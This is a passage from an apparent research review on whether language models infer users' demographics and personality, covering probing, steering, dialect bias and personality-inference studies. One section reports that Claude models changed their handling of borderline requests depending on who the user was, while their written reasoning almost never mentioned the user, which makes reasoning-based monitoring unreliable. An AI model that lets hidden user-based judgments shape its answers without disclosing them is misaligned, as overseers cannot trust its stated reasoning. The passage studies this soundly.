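| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The probes trained on statements were almost perfect on new statements but close to chance on conversations. The probes trained on conversations worked fairly well on statements, though, so the two kinds of cue share some representation. As with Garg's truth probes, an easy signal in the training text, such as the phrase "I don't have much money", can lead a probe to miss a more general direction.

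The failure is a little less complete than the F1 scores suggest. The probes trained on statements still ranked users in conversations better than chance, scoring 0.65 to 0.66 where guessing gives 0.5. The probes trained on conversations scored 0.91 to 0.92.

The two tests also define a correct prediction differently. For statements, the probe must predict the attribute in the statement. For conversations, it must predict the answer the model gives when asked, so it can do well by predicting the model's mistakes. The study compared its probes with random vectors but not with word counts, so the wording alone may account for some of their success.

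### Film recommendations in matched dialogues

To measure behaviour, Yan, Wu and Le had GPT-4o write 50 sets of the matched dialogues described earlier. Each of the user's five turns contained either a hint at a group or neutral filler. Every dialogue ended with the same request, which asked for five films and didn't mention the user.

The researchers tested nine groups, covering race, gender and age, on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how far the plot summaries of the recommended films differed from those in the neutral version, and what share of the films GPT-4o associated with the group. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations significantly in all five models, while cues suggesting a White user did not change them significantly in any.

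They then measured the size of the internal difference,

s = ‖h(cued) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖,

at the last token, averaged over the ten layers with the highest patching scores. Dialogues with a larger s also tended to produce a larger change in the films. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama-3-8B. For cues suggesting a Black user, the correlations with the change in plot summaries ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. For cues suggesting a White user, they never rose above 0.34.

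A correlation like this doesn't require a concept of the user. Suppose the hints were remarks about horror novels instead. The more a user talked about horror, the more the activations would differ from those in the neutral dialogue, and the more horror films the model would recommend. The quantity s is only a length, so it doesn't distinguish a shift towards "this user is a child" from a shift towards "dinosaurs". In general, a model can't produce different outputs without internal differences, and larger internal differences will often accompany larger differences in output. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge that their design can't show whether the model represents the demographic abstractly or directly continues the subject matter.

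Their results for pairs of cues suggest that the subject matter is a large part of it. Two cues together changed the activations by nearly the sum of their separate changes, but changed the films by much less than the sum. The researchers checked the sum in the activations by reconstructing each combined change from the two single-cue changes in the same set of dialogues. The fit averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.095 when they used single-cue changes from another set with the same groups.

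Most of the internal difference seems to come from the particular remarks in each dialogue. If every hint at a Black user shifted the activations in the same direction, changes borrowed from another dialogue would have worked almost as well as the dialogue's own. But the dialogues have something in common, because a fit of 0.095 corresponds to roughly 18 percent of the squared length of the change.

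### Removing the shared part

To isolate this shared part, Yan, Wu and Le averaged the internal differences over all dialogues for an attribute. They took out whatever overlapped with the other attribute in the pair, scaled the result to a length of one and called it v. While three of the models answered, they changed the activations to

h′ = h − α(h·v)v.

At α = 1, this is an exact ablation. In Qwen3-8B, the reduction grew with α up to 5, the largest value tested. At α = 5, the share of films associated with a racial group fell by 0.128 in dialogues that combined race and age, and by 0.092 in those combining race and gender. Using random directions instead changed the share by about 0.001. On the measure based on plot summaries, the intervention was 2.5 to 9.2 times as effective in Qwen as telling the model to ignore demographics. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

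However, at α = 5 the formula multiplies the activations' component along the direction by −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large instead of removing it. This is closer to steering the model away from a group than to ablation. The strongest results therefore show that the direction can influence the films, but not how much the original answers depended on it.

The intervention also didn't always remove what the researchers intended. Films associated with the targeted attribute became significantly less common in seven of 18 combinations of model and attribute, and films associated with the other attribute stayed at the same level in only three of those seven. The best case was Mistral, where removing the gender direction lowered the share of films associated with a gender by 0.169 and changed the share associated with race by 0.004. In Qwen, removing the race direction in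 dialogues about race and age lowered the shares of race-related and age-related films by more than 0.1 each. In Llama, removing the age direction made age-related films slightly more common and race-related films rarer.

Where the ablation worked, it is much better evidence than the correlations. The average direction excludes most of what is specific to one dialogue, yet changing it affected the films the model suggested after many different remarks. The direction may still represent cultural content rather than the user. A user who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, may get films about Black characters because the two subjects are related. Researchers could test this with a dialogue in which the user is buying a Kwanzaa present for a neighbour, or by asking for advice about something with no cultural connection, such as a leaking tap.

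### Beliefs that show in ordinary answers

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025), a study from the research lab Transluce, infers what a model believes about a user from how it treats them. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers call this a revealed belief. To measure one, they collect several answers and have another language model judge which user attribute the answers imply.

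They then trained a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as "What is the user's gender?" They built prompts covering 80 attributes and kept those where the answers revealed the intended value. That left about 79,000 examples for Llama-3.1 8B and 110,000 for the 70B version. They trained the decoder on 74 of the attributes and held back the other six, including gender.

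On real conversations, the decoder's reading of the smaller model matched users' self-reported gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the gender implied by the model's own answers more often, 73 percent of the time. We would expect this if the decoder was reading the inference that the model acts on, even when that inference is wrong.

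The behaviour tested was quite artificial, though. To reveal gender, the researchers asked for a made-up Wikipedia information box or an obituary of the user, which more or less force the model to choose a gender. Requests for a story about the user didn't work, because the main character was almost always female. For the larger model, and for every other attribute, they found no request that worked on real conversations without a strong bias. The results therefore don't show that the model's estimate of gender affects advice in which gender never comes up.

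Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder that took its input from a single middle layer was often good enough for reading attributes, but that steering the model's behaviour reliably required a decoder that used all layers at once. A probe may therefore read an accurate copy of an attribute at one layer while the model's answer depends on copies at other layers. Changing the first copy would then have little effect on the answer.

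### Following the steps from cue to answer

A more detailed approach traces a chain of individual neurons from the text to the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a particular behaviour. A good circuit should reproduce the behaviour when the researchers set all other neurons to their average values, and the behaviour should disappear when they set the circuit's neurons to their averages instead. For subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests.

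Their main example was the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Llama 3.1 8B answers "Austin". It could have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", or worked out "Texas" as an intermediate step. The researchers traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, including groups for "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but the capital of a different state. This is hard to explain unless the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

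The user-model reading predicts a chain of the same form, from "laundromat" to low income to a low-cost clinic. If researchers found neurons for the middle step, suppressing them should make the model recommend an ordinary dentist while still answering the question about the toothache. The same neurons should also be active after other cues, such as a night bus or a broken car. If the model instead linked "laundromat" directly to "low-cost", there would be no middle step to suppress.

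Arora and colleagues list user modelling as one application of their method. Choi and colleagues tested their decoder on circuit-based edits, and it predicted how the edits would change the model's behaviour even though it had not been trained on any such edits. The test is important because a decoder trained on one kind of data could easily learn shortcuts that fail under a different kind of intervention. But income is harder to trace than geography, because a mention of a laundromat only makes a low income more likely, while Dallas is always in Texas. The middle step would therefore have to represent a degree of confidence.

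### Small changes that models don't mention

Frontier models also change their behaviour depending on who the user is, even when the task has nothing to do with the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, another Transluce study. They gave Claude models 280 user identities through an e-mail address, a folder name and a memory file in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tasks included predicting their own choices in a dilemma, grading an answer and handling requests that might be harmful.

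Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions about itself when the user was a well-known AI researcher than when the user was an ordinary person. Invented people with the same employers lowered its confidence by less, so the employer's name can't explain the whole drop. Some individuals had larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper.

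The models' written reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84 percent of more than 14,000 trials, as judged by a language model. Across 24 models from several companies, most of the recent ones mentioned the user less often than their predecessors, but information about the user still changed their behaviour. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about the user is therefore a poor way to find out whether such information affects its answers.

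Zhong and colleagues gave the models each identity and measured only their behaviour, so the results don't show that a model builds such a picture from someone's prose. The results also depended on how the identity appeared. Claude was 11 points less suspicious of Askell with an e-mail address she had published, but only 3.3 points less with one the researchers had constructed from her name and employer. If Claude had a single variable for who the user is, it should have treated her much the same in both cases, unless the constructed address left it less sure that the user was really her.

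## Is it a picture of the person or a stereotype of the group?

According to the stereotype interpretation, a model may combine many cues into one variable for income and use that variable in its answers, but still have learned only what people write about poor people.

### Can a stereotype be a concept?

Someone who believes that all bankers are rich and ruthless has a concept of a banker, though a bad one. They can recognise a banker from a job title, a suit or a remark about bonuses, and each cue leads them to the same expectations. The belief also affects how they behave towards bankers. A stereotype inside a language model could work the same way. If different cues set one internal variable and the model's answers depend on it, the model has more than correlations between words, even if the stereotype is unfair to nearly everyone.

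One objection is that a concept of poverty has to be about poverty, and a variable that only tracks how novelists and forum users describe poor people arguably represents a reputation. But people also learn most of what they believe about distant groups from hearsay, and those beliefs are still about the groups, since otherwise we couldn't call them false. Bender and Koller would reply that people have contact with the world and a model trained only on text doesn't. That dispute is about what the variable refers to, and its outcome wouldn't change the model's advice.

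A model can guess individuals' incomes equally well whether its picture of their group is accurate or exaggerated. Suppose 70 in 100 laundromat customers have low incomes, but writing about laundromats gives the impression that 95 do. With no other information about the customers, a model that had learned the true figure would guess "low" for all 100 and be wrong about 30. A model that had learned the exaggerated figure would make the same 30 mistakes with more confidence. Counting correct guesses can't distinguish the two models, although checking the probabilities they assign could. Neither check shows how a model responds to evidence that a particular customer is rich.

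### A rich user on the night bus

Suppose a user begins a conversation with "I have £900,000 in savings". The user later asks about laundromat dryers, night buses and recipes for leftover rice, and finally mentions a toothache.

On the surface reading, the savings and the later cues affect the model's choice of words separately. Each mention of a laundromat or a night bus makes "low-cost clinic" a little more likely, and "£900,000" makes it less likely. On the stereotype reading, the cues gradually shift a shared variable back to "poor", because poor people take the night bus in the texts the model learned from, and the model then recommends the clinic.

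On the user-model reading, the statement about savings keeps the variable at "rich". The model should also reinterpret the night bus and the leftover rice, which in a rich person are probably signs of being careful with money. It might suggest comparing dentists' prices, but not a clinic for people who can't pay.

The surface and stereotype readings can therefore predict the same advice. Ablating the model's direction for income would help to separate them.

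Even an ideal reader would give the later cues some weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rich people are 1,000 times as likely as poor people to claim such savings, and that the user then gives six independent cues, each twice as common among the poor. Starting from even odds, the odds that the user is rich are 1,000 / 2⁶, or about 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. "Poor" would be the better guess only if each cue were more than about 3.2 times as common among the poor.

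### Stated identities against stereotypical cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran a similar test on three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations. Each simulated user began with an introduction that stated an age group, gender, race or income level, or none of these. In each of the next six rounds, the user asked for advice involving a food, drink, hobby or character trait. Some items were neutral, such as bread, while others were stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. One item for low-status users was having friends who joke about them being lazy.

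Chen and colleagues' invented conversations mixed stated facts with stereotypes. Neplenbroek and colleagues used templates to vary the two separately. In their most useful conversations, the items suggested a different group from the one the user had stated.

They trained linear probes on the introductions alone, with an extra class for "no information". They added the start of a sentence about the user's attribute before recording the activations, as Chen and colleagues did for their reading probes. The probes were 100 percent accurate on the introductions, but a program that looked for the word "Asian" would be too. The probes' readings after six rounds of conversation about hobbies and food are more informative.

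When users had not stated their race, Gemma's probe classed those with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian 99 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 25 percent and 0 percent. Stereotypes about rich or poor people never led the probes for Llama and OLMo to class users as either.

The table shows the probes' readings after six rounds of items that clashed with the user's introduction. Each cell lists the percentage of readings that matched the stated group, then the percentage that matched the group the items suggested. The remaining readings were other groups or "no information".

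| User stated | Items suggested | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status | Low status | 83 / 17 | 77 / 0 | 89 / 0 |
| Low status | High status | 90 / 10 | 94 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| Woman | Man | 69 / 29 | 55 / 39 | 2 / 6 |
| Man | Woman | 56 / 41 | 61 / 29 | 42 / 0 |
| Black | Hispanic | 24 / 74 | 99 / 1 | 68 / 9 |
| White | Asian | 32 / 68 | 43 / 54 | 83 / 0 |
| Older adult | Teenager | 90 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 77 / 0 |

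For status, only Gemma's results test this, because only its probe had reacted to the stereotypes. Items associated with rich people produced a reading of "high" 66 percent of the time when users had stated nothing, but only 10 percent of the time when they had stated a low income. For items associated with poor people, readings of "low" fell from 86 to 17 percent when users had stated a high income. The statement mostly overrode the cues, as it should in a coherent model of a person. In Llama and OLMo, readings sometimes moved from the stated status to "no information", as if the clashing items had weakened the statement without replacing it.

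Gemma did much worse on race. After neutral conversations, its probe still identified nearly all users who had said they were Black. After stereotypically Hispanic items, it classed 74 percent of these users as Hispanic, compared with 89 percent of users who had stated no race, so stating a race had only a small effect. Llama kept most stated races but often lost the user's gender. It also classed 54 percent of White users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, but the stereotypes explain only part of that error, because it classed 25 percent of White users as Asian even after neutral conversations.

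The researchers also checked which group's name the model gave the highest probability after "I think the race of this user is". For Asian users with stereotypically Hispanic interests, Llama's probe gave "Asian" 99 percent of the time, yet "Hispanic" was the most likely group name in 84 percent of conversations. When these users asked what their race was, Llama answered correctly 99 percent of the time. These results are hard to explain if Llama uses a single variable for race. Llama may retrieve the user's stated race when asked for it, while recent topics affect its other predictions.

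The stereotypes appeared less often in the answers than in the activations. When asked for something like a story about the user, Gemma mentioned only the wrong gender in 8 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the genders involved. Answers about status are harder to interpret because the scoring counted only explicit mentions of a group and ignored the "budget-friendly" options that Llama sometimes offered to low-income users.

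The experiment also can't show whether the models had learned stereotypes or facts about groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues took most items from social science articles, and accepted both stereotypes about a group and its actual preferences. Actual preferences could explain a model's initial guess, but they are a poor reason to discard what a user has said. A taste for beer is weak evidence of gender. People who like one item on such a list also often like others, so six items provide less evidence than six independent cues.

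### Steering back to the stated group

To correct the readings, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the group the user had stated, using the probe's weights for that group as the direction. The stated group's name then became the most likely one in more than 77 percent of conversations. For women with stereotypically male interests, 69 percent of Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned only women, up from 41 percent before steering.

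This is good evidence that the direction affects the output. But the scoring counted words for the group, so a direction that only made those words more likely would also have succeeded. When the researchers steered Gemma too strongly towards "male", its story about the user broke down into repetitions of "son". Some male users in the probe's training data had introduced themselves as "a son".

Steering towards "no information" mostly failed. After stereotypically Hispanic conversations, the share of Llama's answers that mentioned only Hispanic identity rose from 34 to 42 percent with steering. The probe had learned to separate introductions that stated a group from those that didn't, so adding the direction for "nothing stated" wouldn't necessarily remove what the model had inferred from food and hobbies.

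### One message in two dialects

A user's hobbies can affect a model's answer simply by changing the topic. Dialect allows a cleaner comparison because a researcher can write the same message in two dialects. In 1960, Lambert and colleagues published the matched-guise test, in which people hear the same passage in two accents and judge each speaker. *Aligning to What?* (2025) states the test's assumption that, because the content is the same, different judgments reflect attitudes towards the speakers' groups.

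In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models. They compared Standard American English with African American English, which is spoken mainly by African Americans and has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school. One of their two data sets paired 2,019 tweets with translations into Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy".

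They put each tweet into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For an adjective x, the comparison rests on the ratio

log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English)],

averaged over the texts. A positive result means that the model associates x more with speakers of African American English.

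The newest of the study's 12 models was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models do. The models associated African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and the standard dialect with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in the standard dialect. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for the standard dialect.

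Differences in topic, possessions or stated facts can't explain the results from the translated pairs, though they could explain results from comparing real users or users with different hobbies. But the dialect and spelling in the pairs can signal informality, region or class as well as race. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against unusual English could not adequately explain the stereotypes. Individual features such as the habitual "be" also produced stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

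The models gave very different answers when a prompt named African Americans directly. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most associated with the group's name were all positive, such as "brilliant", while those they most associated with the dialect were all negative. If the dialect and the name both set a single variable for race, and that variable determined the adjectives, the two lists should have been similar.

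Hofmann and colleagues attribute the gap to training that discourages open racism but doesn't address dialect. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). From GPT-3, which wasn't trained on human feedback, to GPT-3.5, which was, the average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for the group's name but barely changed for dialect, from −1.15 to −1.03. Training could have produced this pattern by changing what models write after a group's name while leaving a shared variable for race intact. But the pattern would also arise under the surface reading, in which models link the dialect directly to "lazy" without inferring the speaker's race.

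### Dialect in newer models

The bias has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 35 pairs of short texts, with one version in each pair written in African American English. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. All 19 were less likely to say the writer of the African American English version was educated, by 69 percentage points on average. They were also 31 points less likely to consider the writer hireable. Sixteen models rated the writer as less intelligent, and the average difference across all 19 was 18 points.

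In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. The models judged people with names common among Black Americans 3 points more hireable on average, and every model showed an increase. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can easily see. The contrast is also hard to explain if a single variable for race determines hireability. Dialect may instead affect the judgment through assumptions about education or register.

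*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the same 2,019 translated tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They rated the standard-dialect versions as more articulate, by an average of 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the differences between versions, a medium-sized effect. When DeepSeek was given both versions side by side, its effects across the traits grew by 52 percent on average.

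Naming the dialect in the prompt didn't reliably reduce bias. It reduced the bias of DeepSeek and Llama when they rated tweets separately, but increased DeepSeek's when it compared them. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when prompts described people as dialect speakers than when the dialect only appeared in the text. These results conflict less than they seem to with the positive adjectives in Hofmann and colleagues' study, because the prompts named a dialect rather than a race. Training that discourages insults about African Americans may not cover a label such as "Bavarian speaker".

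A small study found signs that models connect African American English with race. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku read 15 matched pairs of sentences and had to choose whether each writer was a janitor or a software engineer. It chose janitor 14 times for African American English and 8 times for the standard dialect. When asked for the writers' names, it suggested Deshawn, Jamal and Tyrone only for African American English. The model could evidently infer race from the dialect, but this doesn't show that the inference led to its choice of job.

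### How status appears in real prompts

Social class shows much less clearly in how people write to chatbots. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10, and collected 6,482 of their real prompts. People on the top three rungs used chatbots more often, and more for work and technical tasks. Their prompts averaged 18.4 words, compared with 27.0 for people on the bottom three rungs. The top group's words were also slightly more abstract, averaging 2.57 on a scale where 5 is the most concrete, compared with 2.66 for the bottom group.

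Topics differed too. In questions about money, people of low status asked how to reduce debts and people of high status asked about investments. But many subjects, such as translation, mental health and medical advice, came up at every level.

A simple classifier using word counts predicted real users' status as low, middle or high with an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the most common class. The equivalent classifier was about 96 percent accurate on Chen and colleagues' invented conversations. The two studies used different measures and amounts of text, but real users evidently show their class far less clearly than users a language model invents to represent a class. So even a model with accurate beliefs about how each class writes would misjudge many people from the wording of their prompts.

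### Imitation and caricature

If a model infers a writer's class and uses it to predict the next words, its continuation of their text should sound like that class. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They gave each model the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube video captions, and compared its continuation with the original on 94 measures of style, including word length, pronouns, sentence structure and word repetition.

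The models adapted only slightly. On Reddit, they reproduced some differences in formality, such as the higher rate of pronouns and adverbs in lower-status posts, but missed many others. Telling them to match the style of the opening words made little difference. When the prompt also stated that the writer was of lower or upper status, the models distinguished the classes more sharply but often exaggerated the differences. Real upper-status writers used longer words, and all four models made the words even longer for upper-status writers and even shorter for lower-status ones. The models also reversed some differences. For example, Mistral and Qwen used fewer words that appeared only once when imitating lower-status writers, although real lower-status writers used more of them than upper-status writers did.

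A stereotype would produce exaggeration, especially where the true difference is small. By one common readability formula, the real lower-status Reddit posts required 7.04 years of schooling to read and the upper-status ones 7.18. But the prompt may have caused some of the exaggeration, because a model could take the mention of a writer's status as an instruction to make that status obvious.

The researchers also varied how much of each Reddit post they gave Gemma, from 20 to 80 words. Adding text made little difference to the results, though with 80 words Gemma's continuations were closer to the originals for upper-status writers than for lower-status ones. This is weak evidence that models imitate higher-status style better, because it comes from one model and one website.

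The labels were also based on groups. The researchers found lower-status writers through subjects such as poverty and frugality, and upper-status writers through hobbies such as golf and sailing. They checked that the two groups' writing differed in readability as earlier research predicted, but didn't know any writer's income. A golfer with large debts would count as upper status, so a model that correctly inferred the debts and wrote accordingly could score badly.

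### Is failing to write in a style failing to represent it?

A model that recognises a dialect well may still use it less than its speakers do. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested three model configurations on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. The models had to detect five grammatical features of the dialect and, in a separate task, continue the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on detected the features best, with an F1 score of 0.91, but used the least African American English in its continuations. All three configurations used less of it than the human speakers did.

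Training may explain the gap. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets, and the models that score answers during training often give higher scores to answers in the standard dialect. This training could teach a chatbot to avoid a style it recognises. Chatbots also learn to write as an assistant instead of continuing in the user's voice.

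So the models in Bassignana and colleagues' experiment may have represented the writers' class even though they imitated the writers weakly. Naming the class in the prompt changed their output, which counts against the idea that they had already inferred it from the 25 words and made full use of it. The change also shows that the models had learned to link each class with a style of writing. They may have failed to infer the class from the opening words, or failed to apply the inference to style. Probing the activations after those 25 words, and comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a word-count classifier, could help to show which step failed.

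## Do models grasp psychological traits or the wording of questionnaires?

Researchers who test whether models can infer personality have no record like a payslip to check the answers against, so they rely on self-report scales. People rate themselves, often from 1 to 5, on short statements called items, such as "I am the life of the party" or "I keep in the background". The psychologist reverses the ratings of items that describe the opposite of the trait, then averages all the ratings into a score.

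The most common scales measure the Big Five traits: openness (imagination and curiosity), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low).

### Traits that came from words

Psychologists found these five traits by studying vocabulary. According to the lexical hypothesis, people develop words for the differences between people that matter to them, and the more important a difference is, the more likely it is to have a single word. *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) describes how researchers asked people to rate themselves on prominent adjectives and looked for groups of ratings that rose and fell together.

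Factor analysis is the method for finding such groups. It treats each rating as x = λf + e, where f is a hidden trait, λ is how strongly the rating depends on it, and e is everything else. If the ratings are standardised, two that depend on the same trait with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Word co-occurrence had the same form in the laundromat example.

However, ratings can correlate because of what the words mean or because of what people are like. "Talkative" and "chatty" mean nearly the same thing, so anyone who understands English and answers consistently will rate them alike. "Talkative" and "cheerful" mean different things, so their ratings correlate only if talkative people tend to see themselves as cheerful. Factor analysis does not distinguish between these two kinds of correlation.

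*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) extracted similarities between 435 adjectives from language models, without using data about individuals, and compared their structure with that of human ratings. The first three factors matched with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. A model can therefore contain much of the structure of personality without information about any particular person.

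For traits, then, a psychological concept and a correlation between words overlap far more than they do for age or income, but two tests can still distinguish them. A model with a concept of extraversion should recognise an outgoing person from text in which they don't describe themselves, and should predict answers to questionnaire items worded differently from those it has seen.

### What a correlation of 0.29 means

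In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz tried the first of these with 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire between 2007 and 2012. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's last 200 status updates, in batches of 20, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. Neither model had any training for the task.

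The correlation between the models' scores and the self-ratings averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 across traits and models. The average was 0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5.

A correlation of 0.29 means that the models' predictions from the posts account for about 8 percent of the variation in people's self-ratings, since the share a linear prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that has to pick the more extraverted of two random users will be right about 59 percent of the time.

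Peters and Matz cite an earlier model, based on word use, that did better than the language models. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with people's actual scores, which accounts for 14 percent of the variation. However, it had the advantage of training on Facebook text from people whose scores were known. No method could predict the scores perfectly, because self-ratings contain errors and 200 status updates leave out most of a person's life.

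How models compare with human judges is less clear. *Profile-LLM* (2025) says that word-based models sometimes outperform human judges, but two of the three studies it cites used Facebook Likes instead of words.

Both models also made larger errors for men than for women on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. The published test statistics imply that women in the sample rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did, but GPT-4's scores put the gap at about 0.9. Women rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations more neurotic, but the models' scores showed no significant difference. A stereotype of women as kind could explain the exaggerated gap in agreeableness, but so could a real difference in how warmly men and women write on Facebook.

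But the models did more than guess a user's gender and apply a stereotype. When Peters and Matz removed the average difference between men and women from the models' scores, the correlations with self-ratings didn't change significantly. The evidence on age is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, and GPT-4's errors didn't differ by age.

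### Interviews, diaries and streams of thought

Newer models have not clearly done better with real conversations. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had four models, including GPT-5-Mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, estimate the traits of 518 American adults from interviews about their daily lives and recent good and bad experiences. The transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words, and the speakers had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire.

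The highest correlation between the models' ratings and the speakers' self-ratings for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. For the item "is outgoing, sociable", the correlation was negative in every model, so speakers the models rated as more sociable tended to rate themselves as slightly less sociable. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little.

The models were nevertheless consistent. GPT-4.1-Mini gave nearly the same trait scores when it rated the same interviews again (agreement of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect). Scores from different models also agreed with each other, at 0.54 to 0.76 on the five traits, far more than any matched the speakers' ratings of themselves. The models seem to share an idea of how an anxious person sounds, for example, but it barely matches who calls themselves anxious. We would expect this if the models had learned a common stereotype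 of each trait.

The test was hard, though. Two items per trait give a noisy score. The researchers also removed punctuation and common function words from the transcripts before giving them to the models, which can turn "not happy" into "happy".

Training on the interviews didn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on the same collection and fitted simple regressions to embeddings of the transcripts, but every correlation with the self-ratings stayed below 0.26. The interviews may contain little information about the self-ratings, or they may have been too few. A test set of one fifth of the collection has about 104 people, and a correlation of 0.25 in a group that size is compatible with a true value from 0.06 to 0.42. Direct prompting had no clear advantage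 over the regressions, so this is another case in which language models fail to beat a simpler use of the text.

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) reached a much more favourable result with more personal material. It had language models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better, and the models did as well as ones built for the purpose. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study didn't test the models directly against judgments by friends or family, and researchers don't yet know whether AI and people rely on the same signals.

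The kind of text may explain much of the difference. Someone writing down whatever comes to mind may say "I keep worrying about Monday", which nearly answers the questionnaire item "I worry about things". A firefighter who describes a difficult call in an interview reveals more about the job than about how they compare with other people. If so, the better scores come partly from text that nearly states the trait, much as GPT-4 could work out a Reddit user's age from the user's memory of the moon landing.

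Other results fall in between. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reached correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text, but its confidence scores were unreliable. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-ratings increased as researchers customised the model more, and untrained language models did worst.

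### From one questionnaire to nine others

Models do much better when they start from questionnaire answers. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash the answers of 816 people in China to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. They asked the models to play each person and fill in nine other questionnaires that the person had also completed, on subjects including stress, anxiety, resilience and attitudes to the future.

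The main test compared patterns across the sample rather than individuals. For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated the correlation in the models' answers and in the human answers. For example, if anxious people in the sample also reported more stress, the test showed whether the anxious people that the model played did too. The human correlations accounted for more than 88 percent of the variation in the models' correlations.

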